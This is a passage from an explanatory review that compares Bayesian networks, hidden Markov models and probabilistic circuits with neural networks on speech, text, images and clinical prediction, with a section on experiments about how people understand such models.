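| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% | 23.6% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer, one frame | 29.4% | 26.0% |
| One hidden layer, five more frames on each side | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers | 19.6% | 17.1% |
| Seven layers, better training labels | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| The same, with two thirds of the weights removed | 18.5% | 16.1% |
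| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, several passes | 18.6% | 17.1% |

A neural network with one hidden layer and one frame of input did worse than the Gaussian mixtures. The improvement came from adding neighbouring frames and, above all, more layers. Size does not explain the improvement, because the final network had 15.2 million non-zero weights, about half as many parameters as the mixtures.

Hinton and colleagues illustrate the mixtures' weakness with points that lie close to the surface of a sphere. A few numbers describe the sphere, but covering its surface takes a great many bell curves. A mixture also attributes each frame to a single component. If two independent features of a sound have ten variants each, a mixture needs 100 components to cover the combinations, while a neural network can use separate units for each feature and may need only about 20.

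The gain varied between tasks. On YouTube videos, the word error rate fell from 52.3% to 47.6%, but on broadcast news it fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%. In a voice search test, the share of sentences with an error fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. The researchers came from the groups that had built the new systems, but they compared these systems with carefully tuned versions of the old ones.

These first successful systems still needed the hidden Markov model to handle time. They also needed the older recogniser for training, because it matched each frame of a transcribed recording to a state, and the neural network learned from these matches as labels. In the voice search tests, a more accurate older recogniser led to a more accurate neural network. An engineer could still see which sound the system had assigned to each moment, but could no longer trace that choice to a set of averages and variances.

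By 2015, a system that combined recurrent and convolutional neural networks, trained on 2,000 hours of data, had reduced the error rate on the second test set to 8.0%. Many later recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper (2022), use a single neural network to turn sound into text, with no hidden Markov model.

### Text

A hidden Markov model can also predict the next word of a text. Each hidden state has its own probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. Researchers usually measure these predictions by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per word. A perplexity of 100 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

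Hidden Markov models had performed so badly at language modeling that researchers had largely abandoned them for it. Chiu and Rush suspected that the models were too small, and in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (2020) they trained one with 32,768 states. A full transition table would have about a billion entries, and calculating the exact probability of a text would use all of them at every word. They therefore divided the states into 128 groups of 256 and allowed only one group to produce each word. This leaves 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible transitions between any two consecutive words in a text.

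The table shows test perplexities on Penn Treebank (news text) and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). An LSTM is a neural network that processes a text one word at a time and updates a memory made of many continuous numbers.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of five-word sequences | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| Simple neural network, four previous words | 152.0 | 195.0 |
| Hidden Markov model, 32,768 states | 116.0 | 158.2 |
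| Small LSTM | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| Large, heavily tuned LSTM | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The new hidden Markov model had a perplexity of 125.0 on the Penn Treebank validation text, compared with 284.6 for an earlier one with 900 states. Scale helped a great deal, but the best LSTM still assigned the correct word about twice the probability, on average, that the new hidden Markov model did. The small LSTM also did better than the new hidden Markov model, with a similar amount of computation and about a third as many parameters.

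Part of Chiu and Rush's result depended on the separate clustering method they used to form the word groups. According to *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (2022), uniform groups would have raised validation perplexity on Penn Treebank by 10 points. That paper's hidden Markov model, which used no such groups, had a test perplexity of 126.4.

The model is also less readable than its graph. The graph has only two kinds of arrow, but the model has 32,768 states that nobody has named. A neural network calculates the probability tables from lists of numbers that represent the states and words, which makes the table entries harder to trace back to the data. The network also made the tables more accurate. In a version with half as many states, filling in the tables directly took 423 million parameters instead of 7.2 million and raised validation perplexity from 134 to 169.

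One limit on the accuracy of a hidden Markov model is that all the information earlier words give about later ones has to pass through a single hidden state. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) gives the general bound that a hidden variable with h states can carry at most log₂ h bits of information between the variables on either side of it. With 32,768 states the limit is 15 bits, and doubling the number of states adds only one more.

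The other limit is on how many different words the model can predict confidently. Its prediction is a weighted average of the word probabilities in its states, so a word can get a probability above 50% only if at least one state gives it more than 50%. Each state can do this for at most one word. A model with 128 states and a vocabulary of 50,257 words can therefore predict at most 128 of them with more than 50% probability, even though the next word in real text is often nearly certain.

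Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, tested how much this matters. They kept the hidden states but replaced the average with a weighted sum of the logarithms of the states' probabilities. They converted this sum into word probabilities, much as a Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's large language models) does. On Penn Treebank, the altered model performed about as well as a two-layer Transformer with the same small number of hidden dimensions. On a larger sample of Wikipedia text, it still did worse than the Transformer. The change also makes the model harder to read, because the number that links a state to a word is no longer the probability of that word in that state.

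They attribute much of the remaining gap to fixed connections. A Transformer calculates for each text which earlier words should influence the next one, whereas hidden Markov models and their relatives combine words in an order the designer has fixed. Zhao and colleagues show that some of these relatives can represent interactions as rich as a Transformer's, but only between groups of words that match the fixed order.

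Models with more states have narrowed the gap on easy tasks. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replaced the large transition table with a product of sparse ones to train a model with 524,288 states. It needed 1.57 bits per character to predict text letter by letter, compared with 1.69 for an ordinary hidden Markov model and at most 1.47 for the better of two diffusion models. Diffusion models are neural networks that learn to reverse a gradual corruption of the data. On a much larger collection of news text, split into words and pieces of words, the model's perplexity was 190.34, compared with at most 40.24 for the same diffusion model.

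### Images

For images, the strongest models with exact inference are probabilistic circuits, which calculate probabilities through a network of sums and products. Hidden Markov models and sum-product networks both belong to this family. A small circuit can describe the earlier pair of alarms on one pump. One product node covers the case with a fault and another the case without one, and a sum node weights the two cases:

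p(both sound) = 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.083

Replacing the second alarm's probabilities with 1 leaves it out of the calculation and gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. Dividing the first result by this one gives 0.617, the same chance as before that the second alarm sounds if the first does. Each such calculation takes one pass through the circuit, however many variables it leaves out. One pass is enough as long as each product combines only parts with no variables in common and each sum combines only parts that cover the same variables.

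The usual test of such a model on images is how much probability it gives to new pictures. The measure is bits per dimension, the average log loss in base 2 for each colour value of each pixel. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible values costs 8 bits, and lower is better. Zhang and colleagues give these results for small versions of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection:

| Model | Type | 32 × 32 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels |
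|---|---|---|---|
| QPC | circuit | 5.08 | 5.05 |
| Monarch | circuit | 4.62 | 4.33 |
| RealNVP (2017) | neural, flow | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow (2018) | neural, flow | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| VDM (2021) | neural, diffusion | 3.72 | 3.40 |

(A flow turns random noise into an image through a series of reversible steps.)

The best circuit of 2025 thus did worse than a neural network from 2017. On the larger images, *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) lists a neural model with 3.31 bits per dimension. Compressing the images with the circuit would produce files about 31% larger than compressing them with that model. The latest circuits have not closed the gap: Shao and Liu report 4.64 bits per dimension on the smaller images, for a circuit with far fewer hidden states than the Monarch circuit.

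Some of the circuits' loss comes from the way both teams cut each picture into square patches and treated the patches as independent, so the model cannot learn that a horizon continues from one patch to the next. But the QPC in the table did worse, even though Shao and Liu describe circuits of that type as covering the whole image.

Published scores can also make circuits look better than they are. Before training, many researchers convert the colours in a way that discards some information, and *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) warns that the resulting scores are not comparable with scores on the original colours. With this conversion, the Monarch circuit's score on the smaller images improves from 4.62 to 4.01, which would seem to put it ahead of Glow.

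The gains from enlarging a circuit shrink as it grows. In Shao and Liu's experiments, doubling the number of states per hidden variable from 16 to 32 improved the log-likelihood of an image patch by 97, while doubling it from 512 to 1,024 improved it by only 13. With 2,048 states, a hidden variable could in theory carry 11 bits of information between two parts of a patch. The trained circuits carried 3.62 bits on average, although the data contained at least 8.37, so training left capacity unused that could have captured more of the images' structure.

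### Why exact inference does not make the nodes meaningful

In the circuit for the two alarms, the sum node stands for a pump fault because an engineer put it there. If an algorithm had learned the circuit from records of the alarms alone, it could equally have found this one:

p(both sound) = 0.219 × (0.617 × 0.617) + 0.781 × (0 × 0) = 0.083

In this circuit, a hidden condition holds 21.9% of the time. When it holds, each alarm sounds with probability 0.617, and otherwise neither sounds. This circuit gives the same probability as the first for every combination of alarms, so both give the same exact answer to any question about them. But anyone who assumed the hidden condition was a pump fault would think faults were more than twice as common as they are. Records from a third alarm of the same kind would normally be enough to determine the probabilities, but they would not show whether the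 hidden condition was a fault or something else, such as a power surge.

A circuit for images has hundreds of hidden variables, each with hundreds or thousands of states. Shao and Liu note that swapping the labels of two states, along with their parameters, does not change the distribution. They also prove that states with identical starting values stay identical under the usual training methods. Training therefore has to give the states different starting values, often random ones, and the role a state ends up with can depend on them. In one run, 23% of images kept the same most probable state between the 50th and 400th training steps, and 48% did between the 400th and 800th.

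With exact inference, the circuit's answers follow correctly from its own distribution, so a user can trust the arithmetic without knowing what any node represents.

### Combining neural and graphical parts

Several hybrid designs use the circuit only for this arithmetic. For example, a language model writes a sentence that must contain a certain word, and a circuit calculates how likely the rest of the sentence is to include it. Suppose the language model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two possible next words, and the circuit calculates that the required word has a 0.1 chance of appearing after the first and a 0.5 chance after the second. Multiplying each pair of numbers and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives new probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77. This rule for combining the two parts is clear, although both parts remain opaque.

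Other hybrids put a neural network inside the circuit. *Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (2024) uses one to set the weights of the sums separately for each input, so the weights are no longer fixed numbers that someone could look up. On small images of digits, letters and clothing, this gave better likelihoods than an ordinary circuit with the same structure.

A more readable design uses neural networks to detect things that people have already named, and a graphical model to reason about them. Suppose a camera watches the pump's alarm light, and a neural network classifies the light as on or off, with a 10% error rate in each case. Its output is then equivalent to the unreliable colleague's report in the earlier example, and a positive result raises the probability of a fault to 0.339. An engineer can check this calculation, but not why the neural network classified a reflection as the light.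 If dirt on the lens raised the false positive rate to 30%, the correct probability would drop to 0.207, but the Bayesian network would still give 0.339.

In speech research, Hinton and colleagues describe deep neural networks that detected 21 named properties of speech sounds, each with more than 90% accuracy per frame. As with pump faults, always answering "no" would also score well for rare properties. If each of the 21 detectors were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all of them would be right in only 34% of frames. The graphical model can allow for such errors if it receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The researchers suggested that these detectors might lead to new kinds of recogniser, but the figures cover only the detectors and do not show how accurate a complete system would be.

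Language models can also supply the Bayesian network itself. In *BIRD* (2024), a language model proposes, in ordinary words, conditions that bear on a decision, and makes coarse judgements about them. The method then fits a Bayesian network to these judgements and calculates the final probability from it. The paper reports that these probabilities were 30% better than those the language model gave when asked directly, and that the method beat step-by-step reasoning by the language model on decision tasks.

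They call the network fully interpretable because its variables are phrases that anyone can read. But its numbers come from the language model's judgements, and the reasons for those judgements remain hidden. The numbers may also not be based on records, unlike the 0.9 in the pump network. Leonelli's proposed architecture, whose accuracy has not been measured yet, has the same weakness wherever the language model supplies the evidence.

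## Comparisons on patient records

Hospital records differ from most benchmark tables in that many entries are missing, the outcome of interest is often rare, and doctors may know enough to draw part of the graph themselves. Several research teams have compared a Bayesian network with other models on the same kind of patients. The network came first in some studies and last in others, and differences in size and design seem to explain much of the disagreement.

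### Graphs drawn by clinicians and graphs learned from data

The largest comparison, *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support in Lung Cancer Care* (Sesen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2013), used the records of 117,426 lung cancer patients in England to predict who would survive for a year. About a third did. The models had 12 inputs, such as age, cancer stage, tissue type and treatment plan. The researchers tested every model by tenfold cross-validation and learned the graphs afresh for each fold.

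Clinicians drew one graph, with an arrow wherever they thought one variable directly influenced another. Algorithms produced the rest. One algorithm, CaMML, can learn a graph within limits that experts set. In one run, the only limit was that a patient's characteristics come before treatment and treatment before survival.

| Model | AUC | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.812 | 77.0% |
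| TAN | 0.810 | 76.9% |
| CaMML, with the order of events | 0.806 | 74.3% |
| CaMML, no expert knowledge | 0.806 | 73.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.793 | 75.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.767 | 75.6% |
| Clinicians' graph | 0.749 | 68.3% |

Drawing this particular graph by hand, as the clinicians did, lowered the AUC by 0.057 compared with the learned graph that respected the order of events. The clinicians' graph was right in 68.3% of cases, while always predicting death would have been right in 67%. Respecting the order of events did not reduce the AUC. TAN, a Bayesian network with a learned graph, came within 0.002 of logistic regression, the best of the other models. But the comparison did not include a random forest, boosted trees or a neural network, and logistic regression is itself fairly easy to read.

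Sesen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians missed dependencies in the data. Another possible explanation is that the clinicians' graph had more arrows pointing at survival than the CaMML graphs did. Age, general fitness, stage, tissue type and treatment plan have 5, 5, 8, 13 and 10 possible values. If survival had just these five parents, its table would need 26,000 rows, and the roughly 106,000 training records would provide about four per row. The clinicians may have been right about the influences and still have drawn a graph with too many probabilities to estimate well, even from a database this large.

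The result is complicated by missing entries, which made up about 32% of the data. The researchers treated "unknown" as a value of its own. Logistic regression given only which fields were empty had an AUC of 0.72, so the clinicians' graph predicted survival only slightly better than the pattern of blanks did. Blanks can be informative because doctors may order fewer tests for a patient who is too ill for surgery. A model that relies on them could fail if a hospital changed its forms.

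The researchers also used the network with the order of events to choose treatments. For each of 4,020 patients, they removed the arrows into the treatment variable, which is the standard way to simulate a decision, and found the treatment with the highest predicted chance of survival. This treatment matched the recorded one in only 29% of cases, and it almost always involved surgery. Surgeons mostly operate on patients with early-stage cancer, so some of the apparent benefit of surgery may come from differences between patients that the network did not capture. Such a bias would not be apparent from the network's AUC of 0.81.

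Expert knowledge improved the results in a smaller study. In *Choosing the right treatment*, Maekawa, Jensen and colleagues (2024) used data on 1,094 patients of a Danish online clinic to predict whether the clinic would treat them for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. They trained the models on 932 patients and tested them on the other 162. A network learned from the data alone had an AUC of 0.80, which rose to 0.85 after a psychologist revised the network.

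The revision is easy to follow. The first network based its predictions on scales for depression and social anxiety and on two general phobia scores. The revised network kept both scales but replaced the phobia scores with a panic scale and a question about whether the patient had a phobia. These additions relate directly to two of the four disorders.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of expert knowledge, though, because the revised network also used broader categories for most of the questionnaire scores, and the researchers chose its final graph from four candidates by how well each predicted the treatment. The search that produced the first network maximised a score for how well the network described all the variables, the kind of score that had led Friedman and colleagues' unrestricted networks to model the class poorly. Naive Bayes had a slightly higher AUC on the test patients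 than the revised network, although it needed 16 inputs rather than four.

Esmaeili, Roshanravan and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk factors through conditional probability analysis*, also favoured a graph based on existing knowledge. Among 491 health workers in Iran, 38 of whom had disease caused by narrowed arteries, a graph drawn from the medical literature had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for a learned one. With only 38 cases, that difference is too small to mean much.

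They also report that the literature-based graph was right more often, in 76.6% of cases against 72.4% for the learned graph. The 72.4% must be wrong, because the same paper reports that the learned graph identified 17.5% of the people with the disease and 98.9% of those without it, which works out at 92.6% correct overall. That is only slightly better than calling everyone healthy, which would be right in 92.3% of cases. The literature-based graph found 62.5% of the people with the disease but raised many more false alarms.

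These studies suggest that experts help most when they supply a few firm constraints or better variables and the rest of the model is learned from the data. Only the lung cancer study is large enough to give a reliable estimate of the accuracy lost by using a fully hand-drawn graph.

### Survival after radiosurgery

A Bayesian network did much worse than the alternatives in Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues (2026), *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians*. The task was to predict how many months patients whose cancer had spread to the brain would live. All 1,738 patients had received Gamma Knife radiosurgery, which focuses many beams of radiation on a tumour, at one Japanese hospital. The researchers randomly assigned about 1,390 of them to a training set and about 350 to a test set. Six neurosurgeons who had not treated the patients made their own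 predictions for the test set.

The main measure was the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors. R² compares a predictor's squared errors with the squared errors from predicting the average survival for everyone. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than using that average, and negative for worse ones.

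| Predictor | Tested on | RMSE (months) | Mean absolute error (months) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 350 test patients | 14.90 | 8.96 | −0.231 |
| Six neurosurgeons | the same 350 patients | 12.95 to 14.36 | 7.17 to 10.64 | −0.143 to 0.070 |
| Neural network | repeated cross-validation | 11.40 | 7.11 | 0.177 |
| Decision tree | repeated cross-validation | 11.00 | 6.88 | 0.234 |
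| Random forest | repeated cross-validation | 10.84 | 6.74 | 0.256 |

The figures for the network and the other models are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested the network on a single set of patients and the others by fivefold cross-validation, repeated ten times. A rough correction based on the R² values implies that predicting the average for every patient would have had an RMSE of 13.4 months on the test set and about 12.6 months in cross-validation. The test set was therefore harder by about 0.9 months, much less than the 4.1 months by which the network's RMSE exceeded the forest's. Compared with predicting the average, the forest reduced the error by about 14% and the network increased it by about 11%.

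Uchiyama and colleagues describe the network as comparable to the physicians. However, all six physicians had a lower RMSE than the network, and only one had a higher mean absolute error. The comparison is fair because the network and the physicians predicted survival for the same patients.

The network's errors were less lopsided than those of the physicians, who tended to predict too short a survival, but it too failed to identify the patients who lived unusually long. It also showed which factors mattered most. For example, changing whether the patient had tumours outside the brain shifted the expected survival by three months. The researchers consider such insight more important than accuracy, but acknowledge that a gap of about four months may matter when half the patients live seven months or less.

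Transparency does not explain this loss, because the decision tree was simple enough to follow by hand and its RMSE was only 0.16 months above the forest's. The tree was two levels deep, so each prediction depended on at most two questions about the patient, and there were at most four possible predictions. A more likely cause of the loss is that the researchers divided survival time into categories for the network (they mention ten in one place and five in another). Predictions from broad categories can be far off for the few patients who live for years, and RMSE penalises such errors heavily.

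The study also provides little evidence about expert knowledge. Although the title calls the network knowledge-based, an algorithm produced the initial graph and a physician then adjusted it. The researchers included only patients whose deaths were on record, so the results apply to a group that no doctor could have identified at the time of treatment.

### Networks that did better than their rivals

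Filamant, Raherinirina and Totohasina (2026) found the opposite in *Bayesian networks for predicting clinical outcomes in COVID-19 patients*, which used data on 124 patients, 25 of whom died, from one hospital in Madagascar. In tenfold cross-validation, their network had an AUC of 0.95 for predicting death, compared with 0.91 for a random forest, 0.89 for logistic regression and 0.87 for a support vector machine. The researchers built all four models themselves and tuned the settings of the other three. They conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

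Twenty-five deaths are too few to support this conclusion. At the threshold the researchers chose, the network identified 19 of the 25 deaths (76%), so a single patient changes the figure by four percentage points. They give a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 0.99 for the network's AUC but none for the other models. By a standard approximation, the forest's interval would be about 0.83 to 0.99. Comparing the two models patient by patient would be a more sensitive test, but with these intervals, any difference between them could easily be due to chance.

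The test patients may also have influenced the graph. Filamant and colleagues report relearning the structure in each round of cross-validation, but they also describe a single final graph, which they built from rules found in the records, revised with experts and checked by its predictive performance. In this graph, death depends on the severity of the illness and on whether the patient's condition worsened. Doctors could only record these during the hospital stay, so if the network received either as an input, it had information that would not be available on admission.

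*Construction of a Bayesian network-based risk prediction model for hepatocellular carcinoma* (Ma, Song and Yang, 2026) compares a Bayesian network with one other model, logistic regression, for predicting liver cancer. The study covered 1,204 patients with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) at one Chinese hospital, 76 of whom developed liver cancer. It used 70% of the patients for training and 30% for testing. The network had an AUC of 0.857, and logistic regression had 0.780.

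These results may come from the training patients, on whom a flexible model tends to look more accurate than it is. A test set with 30% of the patients should contain about 23 cancers, and the network reportedly caught 83.6% of them, but no number of cancers from 18 to 28 can produce that percentage. It does match 46 of 55, and the 72.7% reported for logistic regression matches 40 of 55. The training set should contain about 70% of the 76 cancers, which is close to 55.

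A second measure, the C-index, should equal the AUC when the outcome is yes or no. Ma and colleagues report C-indexes of 0.833 for the network and 0.785 for logistic regression, which differ from their AUCs, so they must have calculated the two measures differently or on different patients. The confidence intervals for the C-index overlap (0.784 to 0.882 for the network and 0.726 to 0.843 for logistic regression). In a separate tenfold cross-validation, the network's average accuracy was 92.9%, slightly less than the 93.7% from predicting that nobody would develop cancer.

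Querying the network helps to reveal another problem, in how it estimates cancer risk from levels of antithrombin III, a protein that limits blood clotting. Of the patients with low levels, 8.6% developed cancer, compared with 2.1% of those with normal levels and 3.0% of those with high levels. The network's probabilities were 7.1%, 7.5% and 8.5%, respectively. Unless the two analyses used different cut-off points, the network assigned the lowest risk to the group with the highest observed rate.

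### A dispute over bleeding patients

Some published comparisons use different patients for each model. A severe injury can prevent blood from clotting properly, and doctors want to detect this as early as possible. One British group developed a Bayesian network that predicts this clotting problem from 14 variables, three of them laboratory results. Brac, Levrat and colleagues proposed a simpler tool based on logistic regression in *Development and validation of the tic score for early detection* (2024). It gives 3 points for low haemoglobin, 2 for a high ratio of heart rate to blood pressure, 2 for reduced consciousness, 1 for more than a litre of fluid before arrival and 1 for a drug that raises blood pressure.

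Brac and colleagues derived the score from 984 patients at one French trauma centre and tested it on 2,505 patients at two others. They considered the network about as accurate as their score but too complicated to use when a patient arrives.

The network's developers replied in a letter, *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression* (Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues, 2024). They claimed that their network was more accurate than the regression score, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.83. They also cited the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), where lower is better. It was 0.06 for the network and 0.115 for the regression score.

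These numbers come from separate groups of patients, so they do not show which tool is better. The Brier score depends strongly on how common the condition is. In the French data, where 22% of patients had the clotting problem, a prediction of 0.22 for everyone would score 0.172. If only 10% had it, a prediction of 0.10 for everyone would score 0.09 without distinguishing between any two patients.

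The AUC comparison also depends on which data are used. The regression score had an AUC of 0.93 among the 230 patients whom the French team followed prospectively, the same as the network's AUC in the letter. In a separate, small prospective evaluation, the network's AUC was 0.77 within seconds of the patient's arrival, 0.84 within three minutes and 0.87 after 6 to 15 minutes, when some blood results were available.

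Wohlgemut and colleagues have a better argument, which is that the network can make a prediction before all the results have arrived and update it as they come in. An ordinary regression formula needs a value for every input, so researchers must first estimate any that are missing, as the French team did for part of its data, a step that a Bayesian network does not need. The early figures show, however, that the network is noticeably less accurate when it has less information.

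Both tools are transparent, and a doctor can add up the five-item score mentally. The dispute is about which transparent model is more useful in an emergency, so it cannot be used to measure how much accuracy either one loses compared with an opaque model.

### Sepsis and the boosted-tree comparison

The most informative rival appears in research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Agard, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue for Bayesian networks in intensive care and review earlier studies without adding new data. One of these compared SepsisFinder, a Bayesian network, with boosted trees on 55,655 hospital admissions outside intensive care. SepsisFinder had an AUC of 0.95 and the boosted trees had 0.949. (The review names the boosted-tree program as LightGBM in one place and XGBoost in another.)

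Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost against a strong opaque model, and the loss was about zero. According to Agard and colleagues, SepsisFinder also raised alarms earlier than the boosted trees, on average 5.5 hours before staff gave antibiotics. AUC does not measure this advantage unless researchers build timing into the task.

A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. In another study in the review, with 186,725 emergency patients, two Bayesian networks each had an AUC of 0.97. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, about 38 of every 100 alarms were correct. When a condition is rare, a model can rank most healthy patients correctly and still raise more false alarms than true ones.

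The other figures in the review are hard to compare because the studies defined sepsis in different ways, followed different patients and predicted it at different times. The AUCs range from 0.74 for one boosted-tree model to 0.97 for the networks just mentioned. Some studies tested their model only against bedside scores. One TAN model had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the standard organ-failure score, but this does not show how it would perform against a modern learning algorithm. According to the review, deep neural networks will probably be better than Bayesian networks at modelling changes over time.

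### Why the results disagree

The results vary partly because the studies chose different models for comparison. The liver cancer and trauma studies compared a Bayesian network only with logistic regression. The forest in the radiosurgery study had trees of at most three levels, and the Danish study used naive Bayes and a set of fixed rules. In most of these studies, the researchers who designed the network also built the competing models, and even with honest intentions, they may have put much more work into the network.

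The models' inputs can differ too. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers selected variables separately for each model, and in the Danish study the network used a quarter as many variables as naive Bayes did. When both the inputs and the type of model change, either could cause a difference in AUC.

AUC can vary more between groups of patients than between models. The French trauma score had an AUC of 0.80 in older records from two hospitals and 0.93 in a few months of new patients at the same hospitals. The score was unchanged, but the difference of 0.13 is larger than the gap between the network and its best rival in any head-to-head comparison that reported AUC. Small studies are especially prone to extreme results. Filamant and colleagues compared their AUC of 0.95, from 124 patients, with an established COVID-19 score's AUC of 0.77, from 35,463 patients.

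The studies of radiosurgery, COVID-19 and liver cancer each used a single hospital for both training and testing, so they do not show whether an advantage would hold at another hospital. Cross-validation does not solve this, because the test patients still come from the same hospital, with the same equipment and record-keeping habits. Filamant and colleagues cite a systematic review of 232 models for the diagnosis and prognosis of COVID-19, most of which had a high risk of bias and lacked external validation. This weakness affects regression and opaque models as much as Bayesian networks.

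Selective publication could distort the evidence further. Suppose a Bayesian network and a random forest are equally accurate, and twenty teams compare them on about a hundred patients each. By chance, the network will come out ahead for about ten teams. If only those teams publish, every published study will favour the network. The radiosurgery study shows that researchers do sometimes publish a clear defeat, but we can't tell from a handful of published papers how many others went unpublished.

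## Experiments on whether people understand these models

A doctor may draw the wrong conclusions from a hospital's network even if the network is accurate. Most experiments on how well people understand these models used students, online volunteers or computing specialists rather than doctors, and some recorded only what participants thought of an explanation, not whether their answers were correct.

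### How people reason about causes

Psychologists often use Bayesian networks as a standard of correct reasoning. They teach people how a few variables influence one another, ask for probabilities, and compare the answers with the network's. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, reviews such experiments and finds that people do some of this well. For instance, they know that intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. But they also make some consistent mistakes. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists three: people treat irrelevant facts as evidence, fail to explain away, and draw conclusions that are too cautious.

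In one experiment that Rehder describes, students learned that low interest rates cause small trade deficits and also cause high retirement savings. They then judged how likely small trade deficits were in an economy with low interest rates. The level of savings should have made no difference, because the students already knew the common cause. Yet they gave a higher probability when savings were high than when savings were normal. They made the same mistake with chains. In the earlier medical network, this would mean thinking that age still affects the probability of paralysis once we know the patient has had a stroke. More than a dozen studies have found this error.

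When two causes shared an effect, the students explained away, but much less than they should have. The researchers judged this against a network whose probabilities they had fitted to each student's own answers, so the shortfall does not simply reflect disagreement about how strong the causes were. The effect has also been unreliable, and sometimes too small, in other experiments.

In the pump network, an engineer who hears the alarm and then finds a leak should lower the probability of a pump fault to 0.109. An engineer who made only half the required reduction would put it at 0.307, almost three times the correct value.

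Rehder proposes that people imagine a few possible states of the system and estimate probabilities from those. They start with states that obviously fit the causal story, such as all the variables being present or all absent. The starting point would not matter if they imagined thousands of states, but they imagine only a dozen or so. The first states therefore have too much influence on the estimates, and the variables look more closely connected than they are.

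He tested this theory on 112 students with a network of four variables. Interest rates affected both trade deficits and retirement savings, and these two affected job mobility. Other students got equivalent stories about weather or society. If a student knows the interest rates but not job mobility, trade deficits carry no information about savings. When every cause made its effect more likely, students rated one of the two middle variables 9.6 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, if the other was present. When one of the middle variables made job mobility less likely instead, the difference shrank to 2.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

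The theory had predicted this, because with one preventive link no combination of values fits all four relationships, so there is no obvious state to start from. The details of the fit are less convincing, since in the groups with a preventive link, a version of the theory without obvious starting states fitted the answers only slightly better than a version with them.

The students may have suspected connections nobody had told them about, but this is unlikely to fully explain their error. Two alarms on the same pump may share a power supply, for example, and then one alarm is evidence about the other even when we know the state of the pump. Such a suspicion would be just as reasonable after a change to a link further downstream, yet the error largely went away when Rehder made such a change.

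The students in Rehder's experiment read descriptions in words, without probability tables, so the experiment tested how people reason about a system whose structure they know, not how well they read a network. But the students made these errors with only four variables and with the descriptions on the screen throughout, so a correct graph with clear labels would not by itself prevent such errors.

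### What people accept as an explanation

Software that explains a network's conclusion has to choose what to mention. One long-standing proposal, the most probable explanation, is the most probable combination of values for all the unobserved variables. Another, the most relevant explanation, may leave variables out. It is the statement with the highest generalised Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observation if the statement is true divided by the probability of the observation if the statement is false.

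The two proposals already differ for the pump alarm:

| Explanation of the alarm | Probability once the alarm sounds | Generalised Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pump fault | 0.505 | 9.2 |
| Pump fault and no leak | 0.450 | 8.3 |
| Pump fault and leak | 0.055 | 5.8 |

The most probable explanation has to mention both variables, so it is "pump fault and no leak". The most relevant explanation is just "pump fault". (Since the example is symmetrical, the corresponding statements about a leak do equally well.)

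Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, compared these and two other proposals with the explanations people give. The other two build an explanation one variable at a time. An explanation tree adds the variable most informative about all the remaining unknowns, while a causal explanation tree adds the one with the most causal influence on the event being explained.

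In the first experiment, 109 online participants read a story and wrote the single best explanation for an event. One story was about an alien with a disease that depended on a genetic risk factor and a vaccination. For this story, 73% of participants gave the same explanation, that the alien had the risk factor and had not received the vaccine. The researchers ranked the explanations by how often people gave them and compared this ranking with the scores from four methods. The correlation was 0.93 for causal explanation trees, 0.83 for the most relevant explanation, 0.32 for the most probable explanation and 0.17 for ordinary explanation trees.

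The results for the other causal structure were much weaker. In one version of that story, a fever occurs only when two proteins are present. Disease A produces both proteins, disease B produces one, and diseases C and D each produce the other. Forty percent of participants blamed A and 43% blamed B and C together, although that combination was less probable and more complicated. No method had a correlation above 0.22, and no correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

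In the second experiment, 165 participants rated explanations that the researchers had written. The methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the first, with causal explanation trees first and the most relevant explanation second. So people did not prefer certain explanations just because they were easier to think of.

Pacer and colleagues conclude that probability alone is a poor guide to what people regard as a good explanation. When readers split almost evenly between two incompatible explanations, as they did with the fever story, software that offers only one will give many of them an answer they would not have chosen. The explanation people prefer is not necessarily the more accurate one, since those who blamed B and C picked the less probable cause.

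### Asking readers what they find clear

Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, compared complete explanations of a network. They interviewed or surveyed 20 people from various professions, of whom eight had never heard of Bayesian networks and only three claimed basic knowledge of them. Everyone saw the same network, which described the evidence in a homicide case, together with four explanations of it:

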